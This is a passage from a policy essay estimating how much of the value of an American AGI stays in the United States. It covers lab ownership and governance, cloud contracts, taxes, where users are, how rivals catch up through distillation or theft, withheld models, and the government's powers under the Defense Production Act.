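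The general vote fills only three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust had four members and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its prospectus, and the members choose their own successors. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Final authority therefore rests with the founders, employees and trustees, and no government appoints any of them.

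OpenAI's ownership is harder to determine because it filed its own draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026. After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned 26%. In March 2026, OpenAI closed a funding round with $122 billion of committed capital, co-led by the Japanese investor SoftBank (MoneyWeek, *OpenAI starts IPO process with SEC filing*). Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion. If that figure includes the new money and the round diluted all shareholders equally, Microsoft now owns about 23% and the Foundation about 22%. The Foundation keeps control whatever its percentage because it has special governance rights (The Energy Mag, *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets*, 2026).

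Alphabet is the sole owner of Google DeepMind. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own far less than half of the company but hold about half of the votes, because their shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX owns xAI, and Elon Musk has long held most of SpaceX's votes through a similar arrangement.

All of these companies have taken foreign money, but the amount is hard to measure. SoftBank owns more than a tenth of OpenAI and is probably the largest foreign shareholder in any of the leading labs. Anthropic's investors include Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC; Abu Dhabi's state-backed technology investor, MGX; and Qatar's sovereign fund. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's fund has also invested in xAI. An arm of Taiwan's TSMC bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale that accompanied the public one. Google, AMD and Broadcom bought $13.5 billion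 of those shares, which left at most $12.5 billion for TSMC, or about 1% of the company.

Foreign investors hold a little under a fifth of ordinary American shares, according to the Federal Reserve's accounts. The last column of the table adjusts that figure for known foreign investors. Its numbers are rough estimates, not reported figures.

| Lab | Largest owners | Who controls it | American share of profits |
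|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | Founders and a trust | 65–85% |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, OpenAI Foundation, SoftBank | OpenAI Foundation | 50–75% |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Page and Brin | 75–85% |
| xAI | SpaceX | Musk | 70–90% |

OpenAI has the widest range because it is unclear whether to count the Foundation's stake as American. The Foundation is an American charity, but its purpose is to benefit humanity, and it has promised an initial $25 billion for work on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Any cure it funds would help patients everywhere. Counting the stake as American gives about 75%, and not counting it as American gives about 50%.

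Sovereign funds own shares in these labs but have little say in how they are run. A Gulf state with a few percent of Anthropic would profit if Anthropic built AGI, but it could not elect a director. In a 2025 staff memo that Wired obtained, Dario Amodei reluctantly accepted this trade, writing that Gulf investment would probably enrich "dictators" but that it would be hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from it.

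### Duties to humanity

Both Anthropic and the for-profit part of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of the people the company affects, a list that does not include the country where the company has its headquarters.

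The duty is quite weak in practice. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where generally only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors strike the balance, and directors can defend almost any considered decision. They could refuse the US government exclusive use of a model because humanity includes people in other countries, or grant it on the theory that an American lead is good for humanity, which is roughly what Anthropic argues in its essay on competition with China.

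When OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general secured a stricter rule for questions of safety and security, on which directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can also supervise the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity. These state officials therefore have some legal power over OpenAI, but their duty is to protect the charity's purpose, not to help the federal government win a race to AGI.

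The other two labs have no comparable commitments. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped that status in 2024. The controlling shareholders of these companies can decide more freely, and a president who wanted cooperation would know to approach them.

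### Cloud providers as landlords, resellers and owners

Amazon and Google also rent computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. By Lichtenberg's figures, Google has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion. For every dollar invested, Anthropic has committed to pay Google about $3.70 and Amazon about $6.10.

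Much of that revenue will go on chips, buildings and electricity. But the cloud companies have a safer claim than the shareholders, because Anthropic owes them the money even if another lab reaches AGI first. Some of the investment is also tied to the hardware. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more as Anthropic met milestones, according to the investment firm InterCapital. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and it paid half of that early when Anthropic went public.

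The cloud providers also resell Anthropic's models and keep a fee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that their marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025, and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that this arrangement lets the cloud providers see its prices and terms, and that they might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. Google and Amazon both sell competing models.

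Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. It has invested $13 billion in the company, and OpenAI has said it would spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). In early 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the following three months it received another $10 billion, about 11% of its total revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Microsoft does not disclose how much of its revenue from OpenAI is profit.

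Some of that money comes from a direct share of OpenAI's revenue, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20%. The payments run until 2030 and their total is capped. The Information reported that the cap was $38 billion, which Reuters could not verify. If both figures are right, the payments would reach the cap once OpenAI had earned $190 billion of the revenue they apply to. A company with AGI might earn that quickly. Microsoft's shares would matter far more, because no cap applies to them and a 23% stake was worth almost $200 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

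These companies have also invested in more than one competing lab. Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, said in February 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, though the contract can end sooner, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Which American lab reaches AGI first therefore matters less for American income than one might think.

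Control is harder to trace through these contracts. A cloud provider can set conditions for financing and delivery, and it has some remedies if a lab stops paying rent. These rights give it more influence than its non-voting shares do. Zinner points out, however, that having them does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### What happens to Microsoft's rights if OpenAI builds AGI

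For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a clause that would have transferred a great deal of value when OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the published versions. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had such a system, and Microsoft would have no commercial right to it.

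The charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract worth billions. According to The Information, a 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This test had little to do with intelligence, since a modest but popular product might eventually have passed it and a brilliant system that OpenAI used only for research might have failed.

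In October 2025 the companies changed the clause again. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would be exclusive until the panel did so, and would last through 2032, even for models that came after AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. According to OpenAI, those methods did not include the models' architecture or weights, so Microsoft would not lose access to the weights when its research rights ended. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

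The AGI clause disappeared in April 2026. Under the current terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison and Foley both concluded that this wording ended the clause. Announcing AGI would therefore not change OpenAI's financial obligations to Microsoft.

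Removing the clause affects who can use AGI and how easily it can be kept from rival countries more than it affects national income. The old version would mostly have moved money between two American organizations. Microsoft would now also have rights to the model, so if OpenAI refused to sell AGI to the Pentagon, Microsoft might be able to offer it, depending on license terms the companies have not published. But if Microsoft also holds the weights, foreign spies have a second place to steal them from. None of the published versions gave any government a part in deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI or what should follow.

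### How much passes to the chipmakers

AI labs spend much of their revenue on computing, and cloud providers pass much of that money on to chipmakers. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September.

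Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, has profited the most so far. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, it earned $65.3 billion in net income on $115.8 billion in revenue, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. That is 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales. About 93% of the revenue came from data centers. Nvidia's quarterly profit was nearly four times Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

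Nvidia is American, but TSMC manufactures its chips in Taiwan. Most of the advanced memory comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, with Micron as the American alternative. These suppliers are also very profitable. TSMC's net income in 2025 was about 45% of its revenue of roughly $122 billion, and SK Hynix's operating profit was nearly half its revenue. Those results cover all their customers, including phone and computer makers, so they don't show exactly how much of an AI lab's spending ends up in Taiwan or South Korea.

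In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, largely because most of the money goes on imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so a billion dollars spent on imported servers adds a billion to investment and subtracts a billion for imports. His estimate rises to about 0.6% when he includes the accompanying stock market boom, since people who feel richer spend more.

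An import figure is a poor guide to who makes the profit, however. The price of a server imported from Taiwan usually includes Nvidia's margin, most of which belongs to an American company. Foreign investors, many of them American, also hold around 70% of TSMC's shares. But wages, factory skills, corporate taxes and the power to interrupt supply stay largely where the factories are. Furman's estimate is therefore better evidence about American production and jobs than about American wealth.

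### What the Treasury collects

The US federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, and most states add their own. Large technology companies pay a lower rate. In their annual reports for 2024, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft gave effective rates between about 13% and 18%, including state and foreign taxes.

Several rules lower the rate. A 2025 law lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment and of research done in the United States. Suppose a company makes $100 billion before equipment costs and spends $80 billion on data-center hardware. It might owe tax on only $20 billion that year, or $4.2 billion at the federal rate. It can't deduct the same hardware again in later years, so the Treasury eventually collects more of the money, but a company that keeps expanding can keep postponing the bill. A separate 15% minimum tax on very large companies doesn't prevent this,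 because it allows the same deductions for equipment.

An American lab that keeps its intellectual property at home also pays a lower federal tax rate, roughly 14%, on much of its income from foreign customers. Congress set this rate to discourage profit shifting, in which a company assigns valuable rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pays that subsidiary to use them. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that the Internal Revenue Service wanted $28.9 billion in additional tax for 2004 to 2013, mainly over how the company had divided profits between countries. Microsoft disputes the claim. The United States now taxes the profits of foreign subsidiaries at a reduced rate, which makes profit shifting less rewarding but doesn't end it.

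The US government collects still less from foreign shareholders. They generally owe no American tax when they sell shares at a profit, and Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends, which could be taxed. Sovereign funds also have a broad exemption. Employees are a better source of revenue, because shares they receive as pay are taxed as wages, at up to 37%. After the labs' recent rise in value, this could bring in a lot even while their corporate tax bills remain small. State governments sometimes give up tax revenue to attract data centers. Virginia's exemption for data-center equipment cost it $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's audit commission.

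These rates and ownership shares allow a rough estimate of two terms in the home-gain formula: *t*, the average tax rate, and *h*, the share owned at home. For *t*, 12% is a reasonable central estimate, within a range of 5% to 18%. The average is lower than the American companies' own rates because foreign suppliers pay almost nothing to the US government. The low end fits a long investment boom with large deductions, and the high end fits an AGI company whose profits have outgrown its spending on equipment.

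The best estimate of *h* is about 65%, with a range of 50% to 80%. This figure is based on the assumptions that American companies earn four-fifths of the profits, Americans own three-quarters of those companies, and Americans own a little over a quarter of the foreign ones. The first assumption is the least certain. If TSMC and the Korean memory makers raised their prices, more of the profits would go to foreign companies even if ownership stayed the same.

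Using the central figures, about 69 cents of each dollar of profit stays in the United States, with 12 cents going to the Treasury and 57 to American shareholders. Using the ranges, the total is between 53 and 84 cents. Most of the profit from an American AGI would therefore probably stay in the country, but it would go to a small part of the population, because the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that American households hold.

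### Proposals for a public stake

In June 2026 President Trump took up the idea of giving the public a share directly, describing "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). For more than a year, White House officials had been discussing a version with Sam Altman in which OpenAI would donate shares to a fund for American households. OpenAI had already proposed a Public Wealth Fund of this kind, which would also invest in companies that use AI. Trump said that he and Bernie Sanders, who wanted a 50% public stake, were not "that far apart" on some of the economics.

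The most specific offer became public in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and wanted other American labs to do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 5% would be worth about $43 billion, or around $125 for each American. If the fund earned 4% a year and paid out all its earnings, each person would get about $5 a year. A 50% stake would be worth ten times as much. These sums would be much larger if AGI multiplied the company's value, which is the main reason to want shares before it arrives.

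The government has taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but in June there was no legal mechanism for a public stake in the AI labs, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). The government got its stakes in IBM and other quantum-computing companies in exchange for grants, and labs that can raise $100 billion from investors have little need of a grant. The labs could instead give the government shares voluntarily, though a company facing new regulation may not feel entirely free to refuse.

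The talks had not produced a government stake in Anthropic by the time it listed in November. Its prospectus described classes of stock for the public, business partners, employees, the founders and the trust. The seven buyers in its private sale were all companies. OpenAI's reported offer was still the only one with a stated percentage.

Even a very large public holding could give the government income without control. If Sanders's 50% consisted of non-voting shares like those Amazon and Google have, the government would receive half of Anthropic's profits but could not elect any directors. Thierer's worry that a government would protect firms it partly owned applies even to a small holding. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and blocked the release of a dangerous model, and the company's value fell by a fifth, the public fund would lose about $8.5 billion. Every household expecting a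 payment would then have a reason to complain.

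## Where the models are used and how fast their capabilities spread

Ownership and tax records give rough values for two terms in the home-gain formula. A third term, *d*, is the share of users' gains that goes to people in the home country. It depends on where people use the models and how much that use is worth, and evidence on these two factors leads to very different estimates of *d*.

### Users abroad, revenue at home

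Sensor Tower, an outside tracking company, estimates that almost 90% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. India is the largest foreign market, with more than 100 million weekly users, according to The Free Press Journal's *India leads global ChatGPT use for coding and data analysis*. OpenAI's own ranking compares countries by messages per person and excludes those where it does not operate.

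By August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The study covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it excludes use through an employer's account. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of adult users mainly use a language other than English, and that the number of users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023. OpenAI measures that growth relative to each region's starting point, so a region that went from one million users to 20 million would rank above one that went from 50 million to 500 million.

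User counts also don't show how much people do with the models. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* finds that the models perform three times as much reasoning per person in the leading countries as in the lagging ones.

For each study, Anthropic samples about a million conversations from Claude.ai, its browser and app service, and counts conversations rather than people in each country. The United States had 21.6% of the conversations in the 2025 data in Anthropic's *Economic Research*. India came second with 5.8% in a sample of 975,160 conversations from one week in November 2025.

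To compare countries of different sizes, Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2% of the working-age people and 4% of the conversations scores 2. In Anthropic's *Economic Index*, from September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Half a year later India scored 0.28 and ranked 98th of 116 countries, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026). Anthropic (2026) found that income per head explains much of the pattern.

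These country figures leave out most of Anthropic's business. According to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*, 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, many of them companies whose software calls Claude directly. The other 21% came from subscriptions.

About two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from the United States, according to Eastmoney's report on its listing documents, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Americans accounted for only roughly a fifth of the conversations on Claude.ai. Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, and users outside the United States are worth little to advertisers. Pinterest, for example, earns an average of $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere, according to The Decoder.

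Revenue figures can also be misleading, because the customer who signs the contract and the person who benefits may be in different countries. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees worldwide. If an American software company builds Claude into a product and sells it in Germany, Anthropic's sale may count as American even though the people using the product are in Germany.

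Government surveys of businesses avoid some of these problems because they cover every AI product. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found in 2025 that 20% of companies with at least ten employees used AI, ranging from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The American figure is a year newer and includes smaller firms, so the two are not directly comparable. Both surveys also count a company that occasionally drafts an advertisement with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganized its work around AI.

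Microsoft estimates how many people use AI from activity on its own software, adjusted for other devices. It ranked the United States 24th in the second half of 2025, with 28% of working-age people using AI, compared with 64% in the United Arab Emirates. This is consistent with Jeffrey Ding's argument that inventing a technology and adopting it widely are separate achievements.

| Measure | American share | Main weakness |
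|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | About 10%, including Canada | Counts free and paying users alike |
| Conversations on Claude.ai, 2025 | 21.6% | Omits software that calls Claude directly |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | About two-thirds | Buyers and users may be in different countries |

### A best estimate of the home share

None of these figures alone can serve as *d*. Counting users understates the American share because the formula measures gains in money, and an hour saved for a lawyer in New York is worth more in money than an hour saved for a student in Lagos. Revenue probably overstates it, because American companies pass some of their savings on to customers abroad. Anthropic also sells mostly to businesses, while OpenAI has far more foreign consumers.

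Suppose that businesses receive three-quarters of users' gains and consumers receive a quarter, roughly matching the sources of Anthropic's revenue. Suppose also that Americans receive half of the business gains and 30% of the consumer gains. The half is their two-thirds share of revenue, reduced to allow for foreign customers. Then *d*, the American share of users' gains, is 0.375 + 0.075, or 0.45. These inputs are judgments, and any value of *d* from 0.25 to 0.6 would be defensible. The low end is about the American share of the world economy, and *d* could fall toward it as adoption spreads.

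With *d* at 0.45 and the central estimates for tax and ownership, the United States would receive about 47% of the value of an American AGI if companies kept a tenth of that value as profit, and just under 60% if they kept six-tenths. A large part of the value would go abroad in either case, though no other country would probably get nearly as much as the United States.

### Why a lab wants foreign customers

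Anthropic's accounts show how much a lab gains from a bigger market. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by 1,368% while its spending on compute and infrastructure grew by 300%, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Training a model costs the same whether a thousand companies use it or a million, although each extra customer needs some computing.

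Anthropic also has to cover about $70 billion in computing commitments for the year from October 2026, and had only $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract at the end of September, according to Sacra. At its third-quarter pace, it would take in about $68 billion a year. If a third of that still comes from abroad, losing every foreign customer would leave it with about $45 billion.

This argument is weaker when chips are scarce, as they were for Anthropic in the third quarter, because foreign and American customers then compete for them. But the long contracts run for years, and a lab that turned foreign customers away during a shortage might not get them back.

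Anthropic announced new offices on several continents in September 2025. Its models are also available through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which sell in most of the world. The two companies received about $351 million in fees from Anthropic for 2025, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic收入结构曝光* (2026).

Foreign governments are also customers. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to secondary schools in Estonia, and Anthropic began giving Claude to teachers in Iceland. Both companies signed agreements with the British government on using AI in public services. These deals give a foreign state some use of an American model, but the company can still change or withdraw the model, and Washington may be able to require the company to do so.

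Most of the computers stay in the United States. Anthropic expanded its deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom in 2026, and LatestLY's *Anthropic revenue surges to USD 30 billion* reported that the great majority of the new capacity would be there. The best-known exception is OpenAI's Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the cluster, which needs American export licenses for its chips. Washington therefore has some influence over the site, but the Emirati government could physically take control of it.

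### Four ways a lead leaks

A lab that sells abroad also makes it harder for its government to keep the technology from rivals. The simplest way for a rival to benefit is to buy access, and the lab can close the account only after it notices the problem. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group combined a commercially available model with its own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites the case, which Anthropic disclosed, as evidence that an attacker's skill and tools matter as well as the model.

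Enforcement also costs a lab revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Most of these customers presumably had no connection to a foreign government, but a company under pressure to pay for computing has a reason not to investigate its customers too closely.

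A rival with temporary access to a model can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, and keep the gains after losing access. The rival needs a reasonably good model to start with, and that model improves mainly on the kinds of task in the questions the rival sends. Anthropic points out that distillation also takes a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls could limit it.

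In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

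The second account seems more likely, though the public evidence is thin. In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese labs had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek, which is very little data by the standards of AI training. But well-chosen answers can be far more useful than ordinary text, and DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A lab needs a great deal of its own skill and computing to train a model of that size, however many answers it has copied.

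Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that lets Chinese labs avoid investing in their own data. Distillation could save these labs a lot of time and money without being the main reason they are close behind American labs. If the American official is right, better detection of false accounts would noticeably lengthen the American lead, but the effect would be small if Chinese labs are close mostly because of Chinese talent and smuggled chips.

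Theft of the weights would give a rival the whole model at once, including abilities the lab had never sold. No lab has publicly reported losing the weights of a leading closed model. The known cases are more limited. The New York Times reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, but not into the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China. The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the lab may not notice the theft.

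Even when a developer shares a model in good faith, it can spread further than intended. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

A rival can also work out the method for itself. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, and published an account of how it had trained the model. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method entirely on its own. But once a lab shows that something is possible, its competitors know what to look for. Better security at the leading lab can't stop their experiments, though chip controls can slow them.

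### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months a Chinese model takes to match a level that an American model reached first. Epoch AI, a research group, combined results from many tests into a single scale and found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

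In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical report put it three to six months behind. CAISI's estimate is more believable because some of its tests used unpublished questions, and a lab can prepare a model for published tests, even without meaning to. But CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the contest, and outsiders cannot repeat its secret tests.

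Four to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the models that both countries had released by then. It may already be out of date, since both measurements came before Kimi K3 and the American models of the autumn. The estimate is also an average over many skills. According to RUSI, some open-weight models have come close to the leaders on hacking tests, but closed models are still better at the hardest work of exploiting software flaws.

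Anthropic thinks the United States could extend its lead to between 12 and 24 months by closing the gaps in its chip controls and stopping distillation. The best evidence it cites is an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If progress depends mainly on compute, Chinese labs should find it harder and harder to keep up.

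Drexel (2026), of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that neither country is likely to gain a lasting lead, because Chinese labs follow too closely and too cheaply. He compares this with the short American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which many of the bomb's developers had expected to last. He doesn't measure the gap, and he accepts that a country might be able to defend its lead if it built an AI that could improve itself faster than humans could improve it. He and Anthropic therefore disagree partly about chips and partly about whether such an AI is coming.

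The length of a lead in months also matters less than how much models improve in that time. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, a model eight months ahead could complete tasks four times as long. If it doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 256 times as long. An eight-month gap could therefore become much more important as progress sped up, even if it never widened.

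### Models held back from the public

These measurements compare released models, but the companies increasingly have better unreleased ones. Withholding began on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI, according to RUSI, published GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it for disinformation.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. It now sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos is available to organizations in fields such as cybersecurity that apply and are approved. OpenAI has set up its own trusted-access program for security work.

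Some models are used only inside the company that developed them. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new attack, found by one of its internal models, on a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers judged that the attack does not break the current US standards. On the same day, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

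Rivals cannot distill a model that stays inside the lab, but they can still try to steal it or to make the same discoveries. Sharing the model with even a few partners adds some risk. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's contractors.

During this interval the company has the lead, and its government has only what the company shares or what it can legally compel the company to disclose. Anthropic knew about the encryption attack before the public did, and decided when to publish it. If a lab found a worse flaw, its home government would gain a great deal from hearing about it early, but it would have to know that the model existed or rely on the company to come forward.

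Some governments got access to Mythos Preview before others. Anthropic discussed the model's hacking abilities with American officials around the launch, and Axios reported in April that the US National Security Agency was using it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it the same month. Testing is more limited than use, because the government learns what the model can do but its own agencies can't work with it. Britain already had a cooperation agreement with Anthropic and staff who could run the tests, which probably helped it as much as its alliance with the United States did.

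Anthropic widened access at the start of June, partly to make amends with European organizations, according to RUSI. On the same day, the White House published an order asking labs to voluntarily let the US government see certain models before any other partner. The threshold for which models it covers is secret. EU law, by contrast, publicly sets out the power of the European Commission's AI Office to demand access for an evaluation, though labs are reluctant to give a regulator access.

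China had no access, and a Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic compared the country to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had set up an automatic Gatling gun. Friendly countries without access can at least use open-weight models, and Singapore's national AI program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A company that withholds its best model from everyone may therefore lose business in countries that Washington never meant to exclude.

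The restricted release of Mythos Preview could have helped show whether Chinese labs keep up mainly through distillation. If they do, they should have taken unusually long to match a model they could not query. But only about two months after the first partners got access, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, which left too little time for a clear test.

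## What American law lets the government take, direct or stop

If a lab withholds its best model from the government, officials can try to persuade or pay it to share. If that fails, they need a law that lets them compel the lab to provide it. Congress wrote none of the existing laws with AI models in mind, and several date from the early Cold War.

### Testing and reporting

The government's mildest power is to examine a model before its release. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, but only because the companies agreed. Participation is also voluntary under the White House's June 2026 order on early access to models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause saying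 that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". An article in the law and policy journal Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have required any of this without a statute.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, also lets him collect information from companies under Title VII. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Trump revoked Biden's order, but a later president could issue a similar one. Such reports inform officials but do not by themselves give them any of the four gains.

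The voluntary system may be less voluntary than it looks. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, a supporter of lighter regulation concluded that testing had become compulsory preapproval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework for the June order in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell what a lab risks by refusing to take part.

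Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft of a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the government make a lab work for it. It allows the president to require a company to fill defense orders before all others. Officials use these priority orders regularly, including for software. A priority order to Anthropic would put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for the same Claude they use.

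Title I also lets the president make a capable company accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the Covid pandemic, but has otherwise barely used it since the 1950s.

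According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must in some cases first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings when the government controls the general distribution of a material to civilians, so a single order for Claude might not need them.

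No president has used Title I to force a change in an AI model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but he apparently dropped the threat within days. Whether he could have carried out the threat depends on what he would have demanded.

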